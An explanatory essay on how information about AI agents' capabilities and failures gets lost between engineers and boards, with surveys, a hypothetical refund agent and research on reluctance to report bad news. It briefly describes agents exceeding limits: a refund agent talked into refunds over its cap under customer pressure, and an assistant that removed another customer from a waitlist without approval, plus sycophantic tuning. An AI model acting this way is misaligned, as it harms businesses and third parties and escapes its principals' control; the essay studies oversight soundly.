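# Why knowledge of AI agent capabilities fails to reach organizational decision-makers

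## What do decision-makers need to know about an AI agent, and who knows it?

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools to do things such as run code, send messages or change records. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software and handle purchasing, and the laboratories that build the most advanced AI models use them in their own research. Engineers, testers and security staff usually know most about a particular agent because they build it, test it and read its logs. Executives and boards decide whether to use it, which risks to accept, and how much autonomy to give it, meaning how much it may do before a person must approve or check its work. Here, a decision-maker is any executive, committee or board with authority to approve, limit or stop an agent.

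Economists call it an information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that another lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, applies the term to AI developers and governments, because developers know what safety problems arose in development and how their models performed on internal tests, and much of that information stays private. A similar gap can exist within an organization, between the people who work on an agent and the people who are responsible for it.

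### What an agent can do

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from vast amounts of text and produces text in reply to instructions. The model cannot pay anyone or delete anything by itself. Developers surround it with software, called scaffolding, that gives it memory, lets it plan a series of steps and connects it to tools. When the model produces a command to refund an order, money moves only if the scaffolding passes the command to a payment system and that system accepts the agent's credentials.

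The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, two properties that people often confuse. Action-space is the range of actions the agent may take, and depends mainly on its tools and on whether it can write to a database or only read it. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how far people are involved, from approving every step to reviewing the record afterwards, if at all. An agent can have a wide action-space and little autonomy, or the reverse, and the two call for different limits.

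Two companies can rent the same model and end up with very different agents. One might let its agent read order histories and draft replies, while the other also lets its agent send the replies and pay refunds. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries treat an agent's privileges as directly setting the level of risk it can introduce. The setup also affects how the model behaves. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots. A vendor's safety results for a model therefore cover only part of what a buyer needs to know about an agent built on it.

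A capability evaluation tests what a model or agent can do. Testers set it tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program or finding a weakness in a network, and score the results. What it tends to do is a separate matter. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls these tendencies propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports experiments on four of them, including risk aversion and a tendency to answer questions beyond the system's knowledge. Systems with similar abilities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which models that developers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

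An executive who hears that an agent "passed its evaluation" should therefore ask what the evaluation covered. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed standard for documenting evaluations, has a section on scope so that users can see which claims an evaluation supports and which fall outside it.

### Five facts behind a decision to deploy

Decision-makers need five kinds of facts to decide whether to deploy an agent, widen its powers or switch it off. The table shows who usually knows each kind and who usually decides. Its account of who decides draws on IMDA's illustration of roles, though this varies a good deal between companies.

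| Fact | Who usually holds it | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents exist | IT administrators, the business teams that use them, vendors that ship them inside other software | Executives set the permitted uses; department heads approve individual agents |
| What each agent can reach | The engineer who configured it; security staff who manage credentials | Executives limit access to data; the security head sets baseline controls |
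| What it is able to do | The model's developer; outside evaluators; the company's own testers | The product manager, within the permitted uses |
| How it has behaved | Business users who see the results; engineers who read the logs | The product manager; an executive if the matter is serious |
| How to stop it, and what stopping cannot undo | The engineer or platform administrator; the vendor | The security head or an executive with authority to halt it |

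Decision-makers need to know which agents their organization has. The usual tool is an agent inventory, a maintained list of the agents in use with their owners, permissions and purposes, but many organizations do not have a complete one. Some missing agents are shadow agents, which staff use or build without the organization's approval or record. Others arrive through software updates. Bill Lewis, a company chair, noted in Board Agenda in 2026 that vendors can add agents to software a company already licenses without new approval from the customer. Unless someone compares the inventory with the agents actually running, it includes only those whose owners reported them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry that staff regularly check in this way, and denying access to any agent missing from it.

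Facts about what an agent can access go out of date. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company reviews a procurement agent's permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow gains the procurement agent's access to contracts and payments. A security head who approved the agent in January may have a record that was correct then but no longer is.

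Much of the knowledge about an agent's abilities and past behaviour is held outside the company that uses it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents and found that the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results. Only four agents had agent-specific safety documentation. When customers assemble an agent on a vendor's platform, the vendor cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which regulates banks, insurers and pension funds, found a similar problem among the firms it supervises. As techpartner.news reported in *APRA warns super funds about AI-related risk management and governance*, AI features are often part of larger software products, and buyers can see little of how the vendor trains, updates or constrains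 the models.

Even the company's own records may not show how an agent has behaved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools can act outside the area that monitoring covers, and that logs can be so long and repetitive that reviewers struggle to extract anything from them. Often the first person to notice what an agent did is someone affected by it. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this and the assistant could not reverse it, yet it would have passed a test of whether it could book a class.

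That case also shows that stopping an agent takes more than an off switch, because some of its actions persist after it is switched off. The switch may also be crude or missing. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

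### A refund agent, from engineer to board

A hypothetical online seller of kitchen appliances has 800 employees and receives 5,000 refund requests a month. It wants an agent that reads a customer's message, looks up the order and pays refunds of up to $200 on its own. A supervisor would approve larger refunds. An engineer builds the agent on a vendor's platform and learns three things about it.

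- The payment system cannot yet issue credentials with a spending limit. The agent's credentials work for a refund of any size, and the $200 limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions.
- In 400 test conversations the agent kept to company policy in 388, or 97%. In 40 of the 400, a tester played a customer who kept arguing or claimed that a supervisor had already agreed. Nine of the 12 failures came from those 40, a failure rate of 22.5%, against under 1% in the rest. In two of the nine, the agent issued a refund above $200.
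- The platform has no switch for a single agent. Stopping refunds would also stop the agents that track deliveries.

The engineer sends the product manager the test spreadsheet with a short note that 97% of tests passed, the agent sometimes refunded too much under pressure, and a $200 limit is in place. The note doesn't mention the missing switch or where the limit is implemented. The limit's location seems like a temporary detail to the engineer because the payments team has promised credentials with a proper limit next quarter.

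The product manager then fills in a security review form, which has fields for data, connected systems and vendor certificates but none for test results, so the security head doesn't learn about the pressure failures. The security head sees that the agent can write to the payment system, reads "refunds up to $200", assumes that the payment system enforces that limit, and approves the agent. The product manager knows that customers can talk the agent into refunds, and the security head knows that it can move money, but only the engineer knows that nothing outside the agent's instructions caps the amount.

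In the quarterly risk report to the chief executive, the agent takes up one line of thirty, which lists it as medium risk with controls in place. The security head doesn't mention what the controls are or that nobody in security tested them. The chief executive then tells the board, in a single slide, that the agent settles 70% of refund requests, the average wait has fallen from two days to four minutes, and there have been no security incidents. All of this is true, but the slide omits even the medium rating, so the directors have no reason to ask about it.

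The example is invented, but its parts are plausible. *Preventing agentic AI drift* (Amla, 2026) describes a customer service agent that began approving refunds against company policy after a customer talked it into one and left a glowing review. Amla works for Kyndryl, an IT services firm, and does not name the company involved, so the story is little more than an illustration.

Three further terms describe what went wrong. Escalation means passing a finding to someone with more authority, whether a rule requires it or a person judges it necessary. The engineer could have escalated the missing cap and the pressure failures together but did not. Residual risk is the risk left after safeguards are in place, which the security head estimated as "medium." Risk acceptance means that someone with authority decides to proceed despite a known risk. Nobody with authority knew that the appliance seller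 was at risk of unlimited refunds, so nobody had accepted that risk.

Naming a responsible person would not have fixed this. Sharma, in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, argues that a named executive must own the consequences when an agent acts. The chief executive could have owned the refund agent from the first day and still have received the same one line. IMDA's illustration of roles has a related weakness, because it assigns testing to product teams and attack exercises to security teams but lists a duty to report problems only for users. How a tester's findings reach an executive depends on whatever escalation process the executives have set up.

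### Not observed, not escalated, not acted on

The board's ignorance could have come about in other ways, and from the boardroom they would have looked alike.

If nobody had run the 40 pressure tests, the weakness would have been *not observed*, meaning that no one had seen it and so no one could report it. The remedies for this are better tests, logs, monitoring and inventories. A new reporting line would only have given decision-makers a more favorable figure, since the agent kept to policy in 357 of the other 360 conversations, or 99%.

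As the story is told, the engineer saw the problem but the warning never reached the decision-makers, so it was *not escalated*. More testing would not have helped, because the answer was already in a spreadsheet. The company lacked a rule about which findings must be reported, to whom and in what form. Such a rule might require staff to report to the chief executive, before launch, any agent that can move money without a limit enforced outside the agent. Staff also need a way to bypass a manager who doesn't pass on a warning.

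Or suppose the chief executive had read all of it, said that the team should keep an eye on the matter, and launched. The finding would then have been received but *not acted on*. The remedy here is a more definite decision. Someone must choose whether to fix the problem, limit the agent, stop it or accept the risk, and must record who is responsible for that choice, when it will be reviewed and what would force a change. In its letter of 30 April 2026, APRA similarly asked boards for clearly defined triggers that allow timely action when AI is not operating as expected.

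A decision to launch does not by itself prove this last failure. A chief executive who weighs the refund risk, judges it small and records the reasons has acted, even if the agent launches that day. Without the record, an outsider often cannot tell this from neglect.

The sorting also depends on whose knowledge one counts. If the model's developer knew that the model gives in to persistent customers but the appliance seller did not, the seller failed to observe something its supplier had seen. The seller might fix this by testing the model, or by a contract that requires the supplier to disclose such behavior.

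### Which facts would change the decision

None of this means that the board should have received the spreadsheet, because boards have to rely on summaries. Lewis, in Board Agenda, cites Microsoft's statement in March 2026 that it had visibility into more than 500,000 agents within the company, and no board could review even a small fraction of them. But boards can rely on the wrong summaries. APRA found that boards relied too heavily on vendor presentations and summaries, and that many directors were still developing the technical literacy to challenge management on AI risks, which longer board papers would not fix.

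A more useful test is whether learning a fact could change what the decision-maker approves, limits or stops. Most of what the appliance seller's engineer knows fails this test. The model's version number would not change the chief executive's decision, and neither would the 97% figure, since 95% or 99% would probably have led to the same launch.

The pressure failures are harder to judge. If 2% of the 5,000 monthly requests come from customers who push hard, that is 100 a month. At the tested rate of two in 40, about five of them would get a refund above the limit. If each costs the company $900 too much, the loss is $4,500 a month, which a company of this size could reasonably tolerate in exchange for four-minute refunds. But this estimate holds only if pushy customers remain rare. Once one of them posts the successful wording on a forum, the 2% figure is no longer reliable, and the payment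 system would not block any of the excess refunds. Waiting a few weeks for credentials with a $200 limit would prevent the largest losses, and a chief executive who knew this would very likely wait.

The board needs less detail. It has no reason to rule on a single refund agent, but it might well set a policy if it learned that the company runs agents that can move money and whose limits are written only in their instructions.

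## How large is the gap between technical staff and leadership?

The appliance seller is invented, so it can't show how often an engineer knows something important about an agent that the chief executive doesn't. Most of the evidence on that comes from surveys that consultancies and software companies ran in 2026. When they asked people at two levels of an organization the same question, the answers usually differed by 8 to 23 percentage points. The questions were about policies, threats and responsibilities, and almost never about what a particular agent can do or has done, so the difference doesn't directly measure missing knowledge.

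### The same question at two levels

Most of the evidence comes from four surveys. *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), covers 351 chief executives and 274 directors of companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue, surveyed in March 2026. *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) covers 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries. The research firm Apprize360 surveyed them in the same month for Okta, which sells software that controls which people and agents can log in to which systems. *No AI visibility, no confidence* (2026), by Protiviti, which advises companies on risk and internal audit, draws on 863 respondents in February 2026, of whom 150 were directors or top executives. *AI Execution Puts Executive Confidence to the Test* (Thies and Jayne, 2026) reports answers from 116 people, 21 of them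 directors, in May and June 2026. Thies and Jayne work for Pearl Meyer, a firm that advises boards on executive pay and leadership.

The table lists the questions that two or more levels answered. "C-suite" means the top executives, such as the chief executive and the heads of finance and technology.

| Survey | Question | Higher level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | Who actually sets AI strategy? (share answering "the chief executive") | Directors 39% | Chief executives 47% |
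| BCG | How much of a chief executive's evaluation depends on returns from AI? | Directors 27% | Chief executives 35% |
| BCG | Should new directors have to show that they understand AI's effect on the industry? (yes) | Directors 80% | Chief executives 79% |
| Okta | How clear and accessible are the organization's AI usage policies? ("very clear") | Executives 65% | Knowledge workers 43% |
| Protiviti | How has AI changed the level of cyber threat? ("increased significantly") | Directors and C-suite 30% | IT and security leaders 45% |
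| Thies and Jayne | Does the organization consistently have clear executive ownership of AI decisions? (yes) | Directors 53%, C-suite 34% | Below the C-suite 57% |

Okta's policy question is the cleanest of these comparisons. Workers' answers are more reliable than executives' on this point, because workers know whether they can find the policy and apply it to their work, while executives probably helped write it or at least approved it. But these workers are not technical staff in the sense that matters for an agent. Apprize360 recruited them from sales, marketing, accounting and customer service as well as technical jobs, and most probably use AI tools rather than build or test them.

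Protiviti's comparison is closer to one between technical staff and leadership, but it concerns the threat from attackers who use AI. One of the possible answers was that AI had lowered the threat by helping "our defence more than their offence". An executive could underrate criminals who use AI and still understand the company's own agents accurately. The samples are also fairly small. BriefGlance's *47% of Large Enterprises Lack Visibility Into Employee AI Use* gives 345 as the combined number of executives, directors and IT leaders, which leaves about 195 IT leaders. If both groups were random samples, the 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Protiviti also counted technology and information chiefs as top executives. They made up about a third of the C-suite participants, which may have narrowed the gap.

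A survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found a gap in the same direction. Half of the security leaders said their organization had a formal AI risk program, compared with 36% of practitioners, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. But the sample included only 57 executives, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to 28 points.

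BCG's results are the most widely quoted, but they look weaker on inspection. On the three questions for which BCG published results for both groups, chief executives and directors differed by at most 8 points. The more dramatic findings come from comparing answers to different questions. Three quarters of directors rated their understanding of AI as equal to or better than their peers', while nearly 40% of chief executives said their board lacked an informed view of how AI is reshaping growth strategy. Both can be true, because a director may know more about AI than most directors and still not know much.

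BCG also reports that boards want to move faster than chief executives do. Among the chief executives it surveyed, 61% agreed that "my board is rushing AI transformation". BCG also asked directors about their attitude to the pace of adoption, but it published the answers only for directors who were uncertain of their own AI knowledge. That group appears to be 2% of the directors, or about five people. The 40%, 40% and 20% in BCG's chart are exactly what five people would produce if they split two, two and one. I would not draw conclusions about boards' attitudes from so few answers.

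### Who owns AI?

Pearl Meyer's work on AI ownership has a similar problem. *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn't agree* (Gerut, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that 90% of directors placed responsibility for AI with top executives and their direct reports, while the executives split four ways. The figures come from an earlier Pearl Meyer poll, which *While AI Is Advancing, Leadership Systems Are Not* (Jayne and Thies, 2026) describes in full. Eleven directors took part, so 90% means ten people. The question was also about the leadership level at which managing AI requires the "most attention and capability", not who is responsible for it. Among C-suite respondents, 54% chose the same two levels as the directors.

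The later poll asked about ownership directly. Top executives, who would be the owners, were less likely to see clear ownership than the directors above them or the staff below them. Directors and staff may each assume that the executives have settled the matter among themselves. Peter Thies offered Gerut a more benign explanation, that executives worry less about a single owner because so many of them have some part in AI.

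Thies and Jayne also found that 26% of directors (five of 19) were unsure what changes AI was driving in their organization, against 9% of everyone else. This is about the most direct sign of missing knowledge at the top in any of the surveys, but percentages based on so few people can change a lot from one poll to the next. In the first poll, all the directors said that the senior team worked as one team across the business, and a few months later only about two thirds did. It's unlikely that so many senior teams stopped working as one in a single spring.

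### What technical leaders cannot see

Staff lower down may not have the facts either, although all of these comparisons assume that somebody there does. *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) is the largest survey of technology chiefs. Between January and April 2026, IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 executives responsible for technology, at organizations with an average of 33,500 employees. Seventy percent said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. More than two thirds said that business units bypassed IT to adopt AI, and two thirds were accountable for outcomes in systems that they did not fully control.

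The same executives expected to have an average of 1,661 agents each by 2027, 38% more than at the time of the survey, which implies they already had about 1,200. The number probably covers only the agents that IT knows about, since executives who lose track of what their colleagues deploy could hardly count every agent that precisely. IBM (2026) also reports an average of 54 incidents per organization in the previous year, about nine of which took more than four hours to contain. It defines an incident as an unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct. This count probably also covers only the agents that IT knows about, and it excludes incidents that nobody noticed, so it is more likely too low than too high.

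Other surveys find gaps in knowledge about AI suppliers and about how quickly AI systems can be stopped. In IBM's *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed*, 91% of leaders said they did not fully understand their organization's dependence on AI vendors, models and infrastructure. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 specialists in 2026. BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags* reports that 56% of them did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident. Those specialists could not have passed this information on to leadership because they lacked it themselves.

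Executives' confidence is a poor guide to how well they know which AI tools their staff use. In Okta's survey, 90% of executives were confident in their organization's visibility into these tools, yet 52% of workers said they had used one for work without explicit approval. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since an executive might know about the unapproved tools and tolerate them. The country results are harder to reconcile. Executives' confidence ranged only from 82% in Canada to 96% in the United Kingdom, while workers' use of unapproved tools ranged from 31% in France to 67% in the United States, and was 55% in the United Kingdom. Some of the country samples are small, but confidence doesn't seem to follow workers' actual use closely. The executives were not remote from the work, since 91% of them led or oversaw teams responsible for AI.

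Question wording also affects the results a great deal. Protiviti asked about visibility into AI tools and tied the top answer to concrete practices, central tracking and technical monitoring. Only 35% of respondents chose it, and even among companies with more than $5 billion in revenue the share was 53%. The gap between Okta's 90% and Protiviti's 35% is bigger than any gap between levels of staff in these surveys. An executive who says "we have visibility" may mean only that nothing has surprised them lately.

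*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, in which 31% reported unapproved AI tools in use. If roughly half of workers use such tools, nearly every company of that size must have some, and most of the other 69% of respondents either didn't know about them or didn't report them.

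Colleagues of workers who use unapproved tools often know about it. Among Okta's workers who used such tools, 78% said one reason was that their team already used the tool and considered it normal, and only 6% said they didn't know they needed approval. In those teams, several people have seen the unapproved use, but nobody has reported it to someone who could approve or forbid the tool. Scanning software might eventually find the tools, but a manager could find them sooner by asking, if staff had no reason to fear answering.

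### What reaches the top, and what happens next

A later IBM survey suggests that information about AI incidents reaches leadership fairly well but often doesn't lead to policy changes. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives for IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) between 14 and 24 September 2026, at organizations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Eighty percent said that an AI incident had reached their board or C-suite in the past year, counting agent failures, exposed data, wrong decisions by AI and security breaches. Only 40% of those organizations, or about a third of the whole sample, changed their AI governance policy or framework in response.

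The 80% figure is weak evidence that leadership is well informed. Executives were reporting what executives had heard, so the survey could not count incidents that never reached them. Hearing of one incident in a year was also enough for a yes. If these companies had about 54 agent incidents a year, as IBM found in its spring survey, 80% of boards and top executives could have heard of one each and missed the other 53. It is sensible to leave minor incidents out of board papers, but the survey can't show whether leadership heard about the important ones.

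The 80% figure also covers only incidents that have already happened. The appliance seller's board might well hear about its refund agent once the losses were large enough, and would then be part of the 80%. A report before launch that the agent gave way under pressure would have been far more useful, but would not have counted. The survey therefore supports the view that leaders learn about AI problems after the harm, but gives little reason to think that they hear earlier warnings.

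Some of the 60% that didn't change their governance may have responded to incidents in other ways. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that an organization may have fixed software or trained staff without changing its policy. Some incidents need no new policy, and a company whose existing rules worked should keep them. The 60% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share that failed to act than to an estimate of it.

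Still, other answers in the same survey suggest that many leaders could not act precisely even if they wanted to. In 98% of the organizations, responsibility for AI risk was formally assigned at board level. Yet when IBM asked who was responsible for bad outcomes from agents, just 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. Only 37% had a formal estimate, reviewed by the board, of what gaps in their AI governance could cost. When governance falls behind, 56% said they keep deploying within agreed risk limits.

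### In which direction do leaders err?

Leaders seem to err in different directions on different subjects. Judging by Okta's results, they are probably too confident about their own organization's control and visibility. They also rate the threat from AI-equipped attackers lower than IT leaders do. However, more than a third of the chief executives BCG surveyed said their board overestimates what AI can replace, and more than half wished directors better understood the difference between hype and reality. The first figure may be higher, since a chart description in BCG's web version puts it at 63%.

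Chief executives have a personal reason to call their boards' hopes for AI unrealistic, because they expect more of their own evaluation to depend on AI returns than directors do. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* fairly points out that BCG measured a difference in perception, which cannot show who is right. AI abilities also advanced so fast during 2026 that expectations that were unrealistic in March might have been accurate by December. Some directors whom executives thought were swayed by headlines may therefore have been closer to the truth than the executives were.

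Boards are sometimes less optimistic than the people who work under them. In the second Pearl Meyer poll, 47% of directors thought the organization had the senior talent to implement and oversee AI, compared with 54% of the C-suite and 78% of people below the C-suite.

I think leaders who overrate AI tend to overrate both its usefulness and their control over it. These errors would encourage wider use of agents with looser limits. A director might correctly believe that agents can now do a week of skilled work, yet not know that the company's own refund agent has no enforced cap. About 80% of each group in BCG's survey demand that new directors understand AI, but this would fix only part of the problem, because general knowledge of AI does little to tell directors how their own company's agents are set up.

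### How far to trust the surveys

Most of the sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they describe. Okta's recommendations include its own tool for discovering shadow agents. IBM sells AI technology and consulting, and BCG, Protiviti and Pearl Meyer sell advice. This influences which questions they ask and which results they put in the headline, as with BCG's five uncertain directors, though it doesn't make the answers false. Okta's survey also included only workers who had used AI in the previous three months, so the 52% describes AI users rather than the whole workforce.

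Respondents also rate themselves, their colleagues or their own departments, and their answers depend heavily on their position. PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026) surveyed about 520 executives with The Conference Board, a business research group. Among executives who were also board members, 95% rated their board excellent or good, compared with 17% of those who rarely dealt with the board. A survey could therefore report a healthy boardroom or a crisis depending on which group it recruited more of. Nearly a third of PwC's executives did admit that management, the group they belong to, could be more open with the board about key risks.

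The most serious weakness is that the surveys do not report pairing people from the same company. Thies and Jayne list as many organizations as respondents, so their directors and executives apparently come from different companies. If the chief executives in Protiviti's sample tended to come from smaller firms than its IT leaders, firm size would account for part of the gap between them.

Even with perfectly balanced samples, two separate percentages cannot show how often a leader and a subordinate at the same company disagree. In Okta's results, 65% of executives called the AI policy very clear and 57% of workers did not. If each company had one executive and one worker, the share of companies where only the executive found the policy very clear could be anywhere from 22% to 57%. It would be 22% if every worker who found the policy very clear had an executive who agreed, and 57% if every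 worker who didn't find it very clear had an executive who did.

### A study that would measure the gap

A matched-pair study would ask the engineer who runs an agent and the executive responsible for it the same factual questions, separately and on the same day, then check both sets of answers against the records. The questions should cover facts that could change a decision, such as those below.

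| Question to both people | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|
| How many agents can act on company systems today? | The inventory, compared with the agents actually running |
| Can this agent change payments or customer records, and what enforces its limits? | Its credentials and the settings of the connected systems |
| On which kind of task did it fail most often? | Test results |
| In the past six months, did anyone have to reverse something it did? | Logs, support tickets and complaints |
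| Who can stop it, and how long would that take? | A timed drill |

Checking the records matters as much as pairing an engineer with an executive, because the two can agree and both be wrong. It also lets researchers classify the failures. If neither person knows a fact that is in the logs, it was not observed, and if only the engineer knows it, it was not escalated. If both know it, the researchers would look for a recorded decision. The study would need a shorter list of questions for directors, perhaps including whether the company runs any agents that can move money without an enforced limit.

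A survey could detect the gap even if it were not enormous. Suppose a survey asked one engineer and one executive at each of 200 companies about a given fact, and only the engineer knew it at 60 companies and only the executive at 10. The engineers would be ahead by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. The 10 reversed cases would also be interesting, since executives sometimes hear from a vendor or an angry customer before the engineer does.

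The hard part of the study would be getting access, because few companies will show outsiders their logs and failed tests. Those that agree are likely to be better run than the rest, so the study would probably understate the gap. Engineers might also hide what they had failed to report unless the researchers kept individual answers from their employers. That confidentiality would be hard to keep if the researchers discovered an agent paying out money without a limit, so they would need to agree in advance on which findings they must disclose. A financial regulator with power to demand records, such as APRA, could avoid the access problem by running the study at the firms it supervises, although staff may be even less candid with a regulator than with a researcher.

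## Why does bad news about technology weaken on its way up?

A matched-pair study could show that an engineer knew about a weakness and the responsible executive didn't, but not why. Researchers studied that question long before companies used AI agents. Psychologists found that people dislike delivering bad news even when it isn't their fault. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how careful engineers can come to treat a fault as normal. Economists worked out how much a board can learn from a report when the team that writes it wants a slightly different decision than the board does.

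### Reluctance to deliver bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested whether people pass on bad news as readily as good news. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the experiment. Thirty-six people each worked on a dummy task until an experimenter came in and said that another participant, who was out of the room, should call home for good news in some cases and bad news in others. An actor playing the missing participant then walked in, and 35 of the 36 people mentioned the message. Of those who had heard the news was good, 82% (probably 14 of 17) also said so, but only 26% (probably 5 of 19) of those who had heard it was bad did, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

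Rosen and Tesser called this reluctance the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. Their subjects had not caused the bad news, so they had less to fear than an employee who reports a fault. In a 1972 follow-up, subjects met either the person the news concerned or a bystander. 85% of subjects who met a bystander revealed whether the news was good or bad. Everyone who met the person concerned passed on good news, but only half passed on bad news. An engineer may likewise find it easier to discuss an agent's failures with a colleague on another project than with the manager who promised the launch.

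Psychologists disagree about why people hesitate to share bad news. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had participants give people their test results. Participants with bad results to give delayed only when they believed the test-taker could see them, which suggests that they wanted to look sympathetic. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine knowing a close friend's exam result. On a seven-point scale, their reluctance to share it averaged 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did.

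People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even when they are anonymous. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. In four of them, finders were less likely to send on an important postcard if the news was bad. The recipient would never have known who found the card, so a wish to look sympathetic can't be the whole explanation. If someone stays silent because they hate to upset a colleague, a promise not to punish messengers won't help.

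People also seem eager to share good news. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, had 114 participants report a high, medium or low test score to a stranger. They hesitated least over high scores, more over medium ones and most over low ones. An executive might therefore hear about an agent's successes first, its ordinary results later and its failures last.

A clear duty to report may help. Head and colleagues had 35 students play a middle manager and pass budget decisions on to their staff. The students delivered refusals face to face more often than by phone or memo. This is weak evidence, since they couldn't stay silent and were speaking to subordinates, not superiors. The Decision Lab also describes a 1986 survey by Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani of more than 300 public utility employees. Employees distorted messages to their supervisors less when they trusted those supervisors,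 and more when their own role was unclear. At the appliance seller, nobody had told the engineer that the security head needed to see failed tests.

Even mild reluctance to pass on bad news adds up over several steps. If three people in a row each pass on a warning 80% of the time, it has a 51% chance of reaching the top. This assumes that they decide independently, which is probably wrong. If a warning alarms one person enough to pass it on, the next person will often do the same, but once someone has softened it, it may not alarm anybody else.

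### Silence at work

Laboratory subjects have no boss, so interviews with employees are a useful supplement. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought was important. The most common subject was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned, followed by problems with the organization's processes or performance, which 35% mentioned. A faulty agent would usually belong in the second category.

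| What employees feared or expected if they spoke up | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| They would damage a relationship they relied on | 27.5% |
| Nothing would change | 25% |
| They would lose their job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| They would hurt or embarrass someone else | 20% |

Fewer than a quarter mentioned retaliation, so a rule that protects jobs would leave most of these reasons in place. The 25% who expected nothing to change may have learned this from experience, since employees who see a decision-maker ignore one warning can conclude that there is no point in sending the next.

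Twenty-six of the 34 also said that colleagues knew about the issue and felt equally unable to raise it. An employee at one electronics firm said that all the staff were frustrated with a system that didn't work properly and that nobody at the responsible office in Texas responded. Whole teams also knew about the unapproved AI tools in Okta's survey. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes later work by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, who found in one experiment and two surveys that feeling powerless plays a key part in employees' silence.

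The interviews are better evidence of why employees keep quiet than of how often they do. Milliken and colleagues recruited from part-time MBA classes after telling the students what the study was about, which may have attracted people with relevant experiences. The 85% also includes employees who had kept quiet only once, and about half of the sample generally felt comfortable speaking up.

### How NASA came to accept damaged boosters

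Fear explains only a little of the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people aboard. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts the events. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. The presidential commission's report made it look as if managers under schedule pressure had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

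Vaughan chose the case as an example of misconduct but concluded that it was a mistake. Her research, summarized in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), drew on more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors. The boosters had come back damaged from many earlier flights. Each time, the engineers and managers responsible for them first treated the damage as a heightened risk. They then found a local cause, fixed it, ran tests and calculations, and declared the risk acceptable. The next flights returned undamaged, and then something else went wrong. Each decision seemed reasonable in light of the previous one, but over the years the group accepted more and more damage. Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*. A company could drift the same way as it gets used to an agent's small errors.

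What Vaughan calls *structural secrecy* kept people higher up from correcting the group. An organization's structure hides what its parts are doing, even if nobody tries to keep a secret. Specialists use language that outsiders can't follow, offices are far apart, and summaries leave things out. NASA tried to prevent this with a review before each launch, in which people from outside the group challenged its analysis. But these reviewers relied on the group for the engineering, so they could question only what it presented to them. Top officials therefore heard before every launch that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

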